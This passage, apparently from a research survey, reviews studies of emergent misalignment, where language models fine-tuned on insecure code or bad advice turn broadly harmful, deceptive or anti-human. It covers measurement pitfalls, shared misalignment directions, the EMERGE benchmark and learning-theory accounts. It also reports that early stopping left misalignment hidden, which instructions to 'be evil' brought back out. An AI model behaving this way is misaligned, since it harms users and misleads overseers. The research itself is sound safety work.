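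Questions also differ in how much room they leave for harm. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves very little, while a question about a risky investment leaves a lot. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate 240 prompts on this without seeing any answers, and the prompts with higher ratings received more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A set of open-ended questions can therefore make a model's misaligned behaviour look broader than a set of routine tasks would.

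Coherence filters remove incoherent answers because a broken model can be mistaken for a malicious one. In *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, the fine-tuned model answered almost everything with code, and produced a web application when asked how to make a quick buck. It scored higher for misalignment than the original model, often because the code in its answers had security flaws. But when code answers were excluded, it scored about the same as a control model trained on secure code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a version of the standard method that drops unrelated code, refusals and incoherent answers before calculating the misalignment rate.

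Dropping incoherent answers changes what the misalignment rate measures. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from a model trained on unpopular tastes in art and music. Of these, 918 were coherent and 54 were misaligned, which is 5.88% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all of them. If one training method produces more incoherent answers than another, the rates for the two methods cover different selections of answers, and the remaining answers may come mostly from the easier questions.

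Nothing in that training data was harmful. A second harmless dataset, of correct answers themed around excrement, gave a rate of 4.52%. Gupta and colleagues point out that unusual data might erode safety training or general ability, and they treat such rates as a baseline for studies of harmful data. Training on good answers to the same prompts as the harmful data is a stricter control, because it holds the topic and format fixed.

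### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues measured a prompt's distance from the training prompts on a continuous scale, rather than classing it as "inside" or "outside" the domain. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the text so far. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Li and colleagues averaged the activations for the training prompts, then defined the distance of any other prompt as one minus its cosine similarity to that average. They took all the activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

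They then fine-tuned six models on four datasets, in 12 of the 24 possible combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations. Prompts further from the training data tended to draw less harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern was not simply due to distant prompts being harmless in themselves.

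Li and colleagues made two choices that make the correlation look stronger. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths away much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, open-endedness could also explain part of the correlation, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data and leave more room for harmful answers. Li and colleagues found no strong relation between open-endedness and distance for insecure code.

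Distance also hardly predicted the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random scrap of text to the end of a question left its meaning much the same, but average harm scores for the altered versions of a question typically spanned 51 to 74 points out of 100. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harm scores predicted these swings better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. A test that uses only one wording of each question may therefore be measuring the effect of that wording.

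The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about eligibility to donate blood became a request for a function that returns the answer. They also rewrote insecure code as requests for technical advice. Misalignment fell in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. Some of this drop may come from changes in content, because the rewriting was not always neutral. In one example, the advice version of an insecure program adds that the safer alternative would be "unnecessary fussiness", a remark that does not appear in the code version.

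They also argue that fine-tuning does not give the model a general evil persona. Across four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75, compared with −0.08 when they instructed the original models to be evil. But the correlation with the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for one, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for another. A persona prompt and fine-tuning can therefore produce different patterns, but this does not rule out that fine-tuning works partly through a persona.

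### Whether misalignment has one direction

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets became misaligned in nearly the same way internally. They subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. The resulting *misalignment directions* mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that removing such a direction at every layer cut misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%. But all the models started from the same released model, so the result shows that different updates to one model converge.

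Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, then ranked 368 *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Replacing the top five with their original versions lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and all three datasets consisted of advice.

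Li and colleagues compared directions across a wider range of data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
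| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

In these models, format affected the direction more than content did. Harmful medical advice and harmless opinions about art gave almost the same direction when both were written as conversations, but the same medical advice gave a noticeably different direction when written as code.

They then removed directions from the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is a single pair of datasets, but one clear failure is enough to rule out a direction that works for every dataset.

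The evidence fits a shared mechanism among models trained on advice or conversation, but it does not support extending that mechanism to models trained on insecure code. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model is therefore an unreliable measure of breadth in another, especially if the two learned from data in different formats.

### Answer length and apparent realignment

Rao and colleagues show how a superficial difference between datasets can look like a change in behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. The model seemed to have realigned almost at once and become resistant to further harmful training.

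The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets similar in length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and realignment depend strongly on surface features of the data.

Realignment is probably real. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from most combinations of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The length control undermines only the claim that a few dozen examples are enough.

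### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

A single rate also hides which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any that fall within the domain of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is:

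shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 0% to 20% gives a shift of 0.2, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared the results with the rate on the eight standard questions. That rate predicted the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not its form. Between fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination.

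An average over the eight behaviours can mislead in a similar way. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift of 0.08, but its shift in deception was 0.43 and no other exceeded 0.07. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% across the models, so part of the large shift in deception comes from dividing by the small remainder between the starting rate and 100%.

The benchmark also tracks refusals, coherence and general ability. Average refusal rates fell by at most 6.3 percentage points, and they rose slightly in two models that had become clearly more misaligned. This is further evidence that lost refusals don't fully explain the misalignment. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no shift. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest average shift, 0.57, but its general ability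 also fell by 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

### Comparing the breadth of two training runs

Suppose a small-batch run gives misaligned answers to 60% of questions inside the trained domain and 12% outside it, while a large-batch run gives 30% and 6%. The small-batch model is twice as misaligned outside the domain, but it is also twice as misaligned inside it. In both runs, the outside rate is a fifth of the inside rate. Askin and colleagues use a similar ratio in experiments on artificial data, dividing the increase in other domains by the rate in the trained one. A fair test of breadth should either compare such ratios or stop both runs when they reach the same rate inside the domain.

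Each run also needs its own control, trained with the same batch size and learning rate on good answers of similar length to the same prompts. Without a control, researchers could mistake general damage from a high learning rate for the spread of a behaviour. They must use the same judge and scoring rule for both runs, and should report the share of answers the coherence filter removes beside the rate of the behaviour. The questions should vary in topic, task, wording and distance from the training data, so researchers can see where the behaviour fades.

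More answers to the same few questions add less information than the same number of independent answers would, because answers to one question tend to be similar. Haseeb and Tahir collected 144 answers for each condition from nine questions. When they accounted for the grouping of answers by question, the 16-point fall in the medical model had a 95% interval from 5.6 to 27.1 points.

Variation between training runs is another source of error, and asking more questions does not reduce it. Of the seven runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, only four came from models that showed it in two runs. One small-batch run and one large-batch run could therefore differ in breadth by chance alone, so a comparison needs several runs at each batch size.

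## Whether the broad solution is the flatter one

A careful comparison of training runs could show whether small batches make a model behave more broadly. The explanation from gradient noise also needs the broad solution to be the flatter one. The usual argument for this compares two rules, "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice if the question is about medicine":

1. The narrow rule contains a condition that narrow data never test, because every training prompt meets it.
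2. A network needs extra parameters to encode the condition, and each of them must stay near a particular value.
3. More constrained parameters leave a smaller volume of good settings and more directions in which the loss curves upwards.

### The conditional rule in a small model

Suppose a model learns from three medical prompts, and a single number measures how harmful each answer is. Training requires that number to be 1 on all three. The model has a general tendency b, which applies to every prompt, and a detector with a separate weight for each medical prompt, u₁, u₂ and u₃. A further weight, a, connects the detector to the behaviour:

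harmfulness on medical prompt i = b + a × uᵢ

harmfulness on any other prompt = b

In the broad solution, b is 1 and the other weights are 0. In the narrow solution, b is 0 and the other four weights are 1. Both fit the data exactly. The loss curves upwards in one direction at the broad solution and in three at the narrow one. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian trace is 1 at the broad solution and 3 at the narrow one. The broad solution is therefore flatter, so the argument works in this model.

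However, the extra curvature comes only from the half of the condition that requires the detector to respond to medical prompts. Training penalises a detector that misses a medical prompt, but not one that also responds to a question about cooking. A weight that affects only cooking questions can take any value without changing the training loss, so the loss is flat in that direction at both solutions.

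The main objection is that a pretrained model may already have a detector. Replace the three detector weights with an existing signal of fixed strength s, which is present on medical prompts and absent elsewhere:

harmfulness on a medical prompt = b + a × s

Every exact fit now has the same trace, 1 + s², so the broad and narrow solutions are equally flat. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent raises a by s times as much as b and stops when b reaches 1/(1 + s²). Half of the behaviour spreads to other prompts if s is 1, and a tenth does if s is 3. Batch size doesn't affect this, because every example changes a and b in the same proportion. Adam cancels most of the difference in gradient size, so with s at 3 it would raise a and b about equally and stop with b near 0.25.

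Saxena's models misbehaved mostly when a prompt contained the formatting instruction from training, which suggests that ready-made signals matter. In terms of the small model, the instruction may have acted as a strong signal and the medical topic as a weak one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on language models found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

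### Discarding information about the input

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) gives a more general reason why a rule that ignores distinctions might be flat. With N parameters and k training examples, the exact fits usually form a surface with at least N − k dimensions. The gradient of the output on an example points in the direction that the example constrains. If some of these gradients are linear combinations of others, the examples together constrain fewer than k directions, and the Hessian has fewer non-zero eigenvalues. In the small model that has to build a detector, the gradients for the three prompts are identical at the broad solution and linearly independent at the narrow one.

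If a network discards the information that distinguishes two prompts, so that their activations are identical at some layer, the two outputs have the same gradient with respect to every parameter after that layer. A related post, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, expresses the idea in terms of features, where a network with fewer and smaller independent features has a broader basin around it.

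However, a language model that gives harmful advice on every topic may discard very little information by ignoring the topic. To give a plausible wrong answer about blood pressure, it must still represent that the question is about blood pressure, which implies that the topic is medical.

Hebbar's own experiments also gave the theory little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the surface of exact fits did not seem to predict which solution training found. In later tests, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach a solution with a reduced number of curved directions. One reader pointed out that the central result is a standard theorem of geometry, and that the link between the gradients and the Hessian holds only for squared loss. Another noted that redundant training examples could produce the same pattern without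 the network discarding anything.

### General circuits

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that gradient descent tends towards general circuits, for a reason that does not involve flatness. A *circuit* is a part of a network that performs one identifiable computation. Training strengthens a general circuit on each of the many examples it handles. It strengthens a circuit that memorises one example only when that example comes up, and updates from all the other examples tend to wear that circuit away. Pope expects gradient noise and weight decay to speed up the shift to general circuits by damaging shallow circuits more than general ones.

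The hypothesis was meant to explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Pope argued that many shallow circuits gradually merge into general ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that gradual merging probably describes most networks but not grokking. Shah thought that grokking occurs in abstract tasks with only two solutions, memorisation and the true rule, with nothing in between. Once a network has memorised the data, its gradients are tiny, so even if it found the rule suddenly, the change would look slow. If so, raising the learning rate after the network finds the rule should speed up the rest of the process.

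Tom Lieberum tested whether a higher learning rate speeds up convergence. In modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, a tenfold increase in the learning rate cut the final phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. But no increase helped on a harder task with permutations. In modular division, a fivefold increase worked from the start of training but destroyed progress when made during grokking. Shah gave up the prediction. These results count against Shah's account more than they support Pope's, since faster convergence at a higher learning rate would have fitted both.

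Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not favour the broad solution. Pope defines a circuit's generality as the number of training examples it predicts correctly. On 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the rules "give harmful advice" and "give harmful medical advice" both predict every example correctly, so they are equally general by this definition. The hypothesis explains why a network would learn either rule instead of memorising the answers, but not which one.

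### Early slopes and final volume

Another objection is that training follows whichever change lowers the loss fastest from the current parameters, without comparing the volumes around the possible solutions. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* compares two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss on its own, with a single circuit that needs 20 correct parameters at once. If every parameter had an even chance of being right, finding the two small circuits in turn would take about 2,000 guesses, while finding the large one would take about a million. Training should therefore tend to assemble solutions from parts that help immediately, even when a simpler solution exists.

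The post also predicts that if two solutions are about equally hard to learn, a network will learn both. It tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which is enough to identify the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. This suggests that fine-tuning would produce a mixture of broad and narrow behaviour rather than one or the other, as in the small model when s is 1. However, a purely greedy process should add circuits one at a time, but in a separate experiment on modular addition they often formed in pairs or triples.

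In the small model, the effects of slope and flatness can be confused. If the model has to build its detector, and both a and the detector weights start at zero, changing any one of them alone has no effect. All the initial slope is in b, so training goes straight to the broad solution. That solution is also the flatter one, but its flatness is not why training reaches it. With a ready-made signal of strength 3, the slopes lead training to a mostly narrow solution even though all the solutions are equally flat.

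*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) makes a similar argument from gradients for models that process both images and text. Answers from a single domain use a limited vocabulary, so the training examples mostly push the model in the same direction, and fine-tuning favours a shift that does not depend on the input. If that shift puts a domain word's score 5 points above a general word's, the general word's probability falls below 0.7%. The paper uses this argument to motivate its experiments. The argument explains how vocabulary spreads more directly than how harmful intent does.

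### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient*, λ (lambda), measures volume instead of curvature, and rescaling the weights does not change it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it using the volume of the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small, halving ε divides this volume by about 2^λ.

A quadratic valley with d curved directions has λ = d/2, whether the curvature is 1 or 100. A flat direction adds nothing to λ. A loss of w⁴ has λ = 1/4, because its low-loss region shrinks more slowly. The two-weight network has λ = 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the traces are very different. A low λ therefore means that the data constrain few directions, however steep those directions are. A broad solution could have a lower λ than a narrow one and still have a higher trace.

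When the small model has to build a detector, λ is 1 at the broad solution and 1.5 at the narrow one. When the signal is ready-made, λ is 0.5 at both. The main objection therefore applies to λ as well as to curvature.

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function, uses λ to compare solutions. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives each parameter setting a probability based on a prior and on how well that setting predicts n training examples. The probability of a whole region is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

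F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

L is the average loss at the best point in the region. The region with the lower free energy is the more probable. Suppose the narrow solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10:

| Training examples n | Narrow solution's gain from lower loss, 0.01 × n | Its cost from higher λ, 10 × ln n | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Broad |
| 6,000 | 60 | 87 | Broad |
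| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Narrow |

The broad solution is preferred below about 9,100 examples. If the two solutions had the same loss, it would be preferred at any number.

A few examples of good behaviour could produce a difference of 0.01. If 1% of the training examples are ordinary conversations, and the broad solution's loss on each is higher by 1, its average loss is higher by 0.01. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, these 60 conversations would not be enough to reverse the preference for the broad solution. With 120 of them, the crossing point falls to about 4,200 examples, so the narrow solution is preferred. These figures are only illustrative. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including one from the prior, which favours solutions close to the pretrained model, and such terms could matter with a few thousand examples.

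### A test with brackets

Wang and Murfet tested whether λ predicts which rule a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. Two rules therefore fitted the data, one that accepts any string with equal numbers and one that also requires correct nesting. The nesting rule resembles a narrow solution because it adds a condition that doesn't change any label in the training data.

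A network's accuracy on the omitted strings is near 0 if it has learned the counting rule and near 1 if it has learned the nesting rule. Average accuracy across 100 networks was 0.31, and most had learned the counting rule. This fits the argument that training tends to omit an untested condition, but some networks learned the stricter nesting rule even though nothing in the data required it.

They then added strings that both rules reject but that they expected to change λ. One set raised λ for networks using the nesting rule and left it almost unchanged for the others. All 100 networks trained on that data learned the counting rule, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Another set, meant to raise λ for the counting rule, instead lowered it for both rules, and by more for the nesting rule. Average accuracy then rose to 0.50. In both cases the networks moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen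 relative to the other's. However, the new examples also changed the gradients from the first step, so the change in λ may not have caused the shift.

### Why training may not follow the Bayesian preference

A Bayesian learner weighs every region of parameter space at once, while SGD follows one path from one starting point and stops after a set number of steps. Wang and Murfet describe the match between the two as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem. The n in the free energy is also the number of examples, not training time, so a model fine-tuned for one epoch has the same n as one fine-tuned for ten on the same data, though the two may be in very different regions of parameter space.

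Even in the idealised SDE, more noise does not necessarily favour the broad solution. Wang and Zhu (2026) use the fact that, at a low noise temperature T, the stationary probability near an exact fit is roughly proportional to T to the power λ (*An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*). For two solutions with equal loss whose λ differs by 10, halving the temperature multiplies the odds on the lower-λ solution by 1,024. If the broad solution has the lower λ, less noise favours it more strongly, contrary to the prediction that noise makes behaviour broader. The earlier comparison of wide and narrow valleys did not show this effect because both valleys had the same number of curved directions, and so the same λ.

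A difference in loss complicates the result. If the narrow solution's loss is lower by 0.01, more noise makes the broad solution more likely up to a temperature of 0.001 and less likely above it.

Wang and Zhu also calculate how long the idealised process stays near one solution before crossing a barrier of height h to another. With d parameters, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the formula is:

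average time ∝ T^(λ − d/2) × exp(h/T)

At a temperature of 0.01, lowering λ by 1 makes the average stay 100 times longer if the barrier is the same height. A low-λ solution is therefore harder to leave as well as more probable. The proof assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a single ordinary pass between two equally good solutions, so it does not cover real SGD. There may also be no barrier to cross. In the small model, a continuous path of exact fits joins the narrow solution to the broad one, and training could drift along it.

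### Grokking as a test

Grokking can help test these ideas, because some networks first memorise the training data and later learn a general rule that also fits it. The parallel with breadth is imperfect, because accuracy on new examples distinguishes memorisation from the general rule but not a narrow solution from a broad one.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured λ in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak while the networks were still memorising and fell as they began to generalise. The Hessian trace did the same until the transition was complete, but then rose while λ kept falling. In this last phase the networks became sharper, as measured by the trace, even though they became simpler, as measured by λ.

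The evidence that λ is lower after grokking comes more from these measurements than from the formulas in the same paper. For the experiment's 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical general one, which is the opposite of the measured order. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the formula for memorisation treats the first layer as frozen, and a general solution that used fewer distinct neurons would have a lower λ. Cullen and colleagues also say that their theory describes which solution is statistically preferred, not how SGD reaches it.

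Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and the relation was weak but in the expected direction. In a second task, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. Lakkapragada also found that a network built to memorise had a lower λ than a simpler one built to generalise. The two networks had different architectures, but the result is a reason not to treat low λ as a sign of a general rule.

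Some researchers attribute the delay in grokking to gradient noise. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) started 170-parameter linear networks in a poor solution. These networks took about 5,500 epochs to reach the best solution, compared with about 10 from random weights. If noise carries a network over a barrier, the logarithm of the escape time should rise in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. The results fit this prediction with an R² of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

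Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate and kept the batch size at 64, so they did not separate the effect of noise from that of step size. The barrier they inferred from the escape times was about 50 times as high as the one they calculated from the loss. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in parameter space. Another possible explanation is that they assumed the wrong noise strength, because in Wang and Zhu's formula the shape of an ordinary well changes the overall escape time but not the barrier term.

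*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), by contrast, reports that general solutions occupy far more volume than memorising ones and that no substantial barrier separates the two. It compares grokking to a glass slowly settling into equilibrium. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* instead describes memorising solutions as a shell around a core of general solutions with smaller weights. In this account, weight decay and gradient noise together move the network inwards. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that existing accounts of grokking as a phase transition are inconsistent with one another.

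*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured the delay before grokking in 384 configurations of a small network. Doubling the amount of data made grokking about four times as fast, doubling weight decay about 1.6 times and doubling the learning rate about 1.4 times. If noise carried the network over a barrier, the delay should depend exponentially on the learning rate. Even without noise, doubling the learning rate should roughly halve the delay, because each step is twice as long. These results therefore leave little room for noise as the main cause, although the fitted formula explained only 73% of the variation.

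Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, also trace the outcome mainly to the data. They treat each training example as a constraint that shrinks the set of low-loss parameters. This is only roughly true, because a better fit to one example can offset a worse fit to another. For addition modulo 97, they kept the network, the optimiser and the number of training examples the same, but split the data so that a + b and b + a were always both in the training set or both in the test set. Grokking disappeared in all ten runs, and test accuracy stayed low. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together towards 70%.

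## How learning rate, batch size and length of training change breadth

Several groups have varied fine-tuning settings and measured how the model behaves outside the trained domain. Breadth depends heavily on how far training goes. A smaller batch or a higher learning rate increases gradient noise but usually also takes training further, so any separate effect of the noise is hard to detect.

### Stopping training early

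Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout fine-tuning on insecure code to see when misalignment appeared. Each run had only 43 updates, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate chosen for that model. At each saved step, they compared the model with a control trained on secure code. Both models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

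Seven runs ended with significant misalignment. For each, they found the last saved copy whose score did not differ significantly from the control's, and measured how much of the task that copy had learned:

task progress = (initial code-security score − current score)/(initial score − final score)

| Model | Last update without significant misalignment | Task progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
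| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

Stopping at these points kept 93% of the task performance on average. The two models that became misaligned in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters.

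A difference that is not significant can still be large. In the final results, a gap of 1.02 points counted as misalignment in one Qwen3-235B run, but a gap of 1.34 points in a DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run did not. Some copies in the table may therefore already have been noticeably misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to bring out hidden misalignment with hostile instructions. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. Under three such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, which is closer to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% than to the control's 21% to 27%. Early stopping seems to have hidden the broad behaviour in Qwen3-235B more than it prevented it.

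The timing also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Truthfulness, tested with the standard TruthfulQA questions, fell in 13 runs and followed task progress more closely than alignment did. Early stopping was useless in two of those runs because the last unaffected copy of the model had learned only 5.9% of the task in one and none of it in the other.

### Lowering the learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide copies of a model from partway through training, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 0.03 times the default. The alignment gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate.

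If the batch size stays the same, this cut lowers the noise temperature by 97%, but it also makes every update smaller, so the model trains less. Early stopping helps separate these two effects. It doesn't change the learning rate or batch size, so each update is as noisy as before, yet it still removed most of the measured misalignment with little loss of task performance. Less training is therefore enough to explain the GPT-4o result.

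The learning rate usually also affects how well a model learns its task. *DataRx* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety training, reports that the higher of two learning rates gave better accuracy on most tasks. So comparing the breadth of two models trained at different rates often means comparing a well-trained model with a less trained one.

### Training loss and learning-rate schedules

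To study the relation between fit and breadth directly, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and a smaller model, Phi-4, on datasets that included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. In most cases, misalignment on general questions rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. Halving the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 would then raise misalignment about as much as halving it from 1 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues note in their slides that the relation was noisier at low losses.

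They then tested whether changing the *learning-rate schedule*, which sets how the rate changes during training, could produce a model that fits equally well but behaves less broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 updates. Some schedules raised the rate over the first 5, 30 or 80 updates and then lowered it smoothly, with or without restarts. Others raised and lowered it in repeated cycles of three different shapes.

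They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in score. The table uses their 100-point alignment scale. A positive correlation means that runs with a lower loss were less aligned.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference | Correlation between loss and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
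| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions designed to reveal harmfulness | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Questions designed to reveal harmfulness | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The largest difference shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of it was probably due to chance. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

This experiment is only a weak test of gradient noise, because it varied the schedule but not the batch size and the runs were fairly similar. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and the smoothly falling schedules converged to similar losses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found meaningfully different minima.

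### Task scores and loss

Schreiber and Goldstein found that breadth appeared after a model had learned most of its task, while Zhang and colleagues found that it grew as the model learned. These findings may be compatible, because the first study tracked a task score and the second tracked loss, which can keep falling after the score has levelled off.

Suppose a model chooses between one secure and one insecure piece of code. Raising the probability of the insecure code from 35% to 90% cuts the loss from 1.05 to 0.105. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the loss by a similar factor, to 0.010, but adds only 9 points to the task score. If misalignment follows the logarithm of the loss, it rises about as much in the second stage as in the first, so much of it would appear after the model had almost finished learning the task.

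In the small model from the previous section, broad behaviour can appear late in training even without gradient noise. The model has a general tendency to give harmful answers, b, and a weight, a, on a signal that marks medical prompts. Suppose the signal has strength 1 on half of the training prompts and 3 on the other half, and the target harmfulness is 1 for every answer. The only exact fit is then the broad solution, b = 1 and a = 0. Full-batch gradient descent starting from a = b = 0 approaches this solution in two stages. In the table, training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

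| Training time | Share of the loss removed | General tendency b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.21 |
| 3.1 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 99.8% | 0.90 |

The model first relies on the medical signal, which quickly removes most of the loss. It then corrects the remaining errors by moving slowly towards the general tendency, so most of the spread happens as the last 13% of the loss is removed.

A continuing fall in loss is a simpler explanation than gradient noise for the breadth that appeared after the task was learned in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. Gradient noise would also produce breadth at that stage if it made the weights drift slowly among equally good fits. But the drift under label noise described earlier takes many thousands of updates, and these runs had 43.

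When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on bad medical advice, all of them became misaligned. The last copies without significant misalignment had completed 38.6% of the training on average, measured by the fall in loss. This is not comparable with the 93% for insecure code, which is measured by task score, but the numbers of updates are comparable. Misalignment became significant after 1 to 4 updates in most of the medical runs, but only after 8 to 36 in the code runs. They attribute this difference to the overlap between bad medical advice and test questions about harm.

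It is less clear whether breadth appears suddenly. Earlier work reported that the direction of the LoRA weights changes sharply at a certain point in training. Rao and colleagues saw such a change near update 200 when they first trained their model on risky advice, but not in the later phases of safe and risky advice. Across all of training, these changes did not consistently match changes in the model's answers.

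### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

The relation between loss and breadth may not hold when researchers change how much fine-tuning can alter the model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). Its researchers suspected that LoRA has too little capacity to learn a new coding skill, so it strengthens a malicious persona the model already has. If so, very low ranks should change little, middle ranks should produce the most misalignment, and high ranks should let the model learn the skill without strengthening the persona.

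Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each rank. Loss on new insecure-code examples fell steadily as the rank rose. Misalignment rose at first, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, so above that rank a better fit to insecure code came with less breadth.

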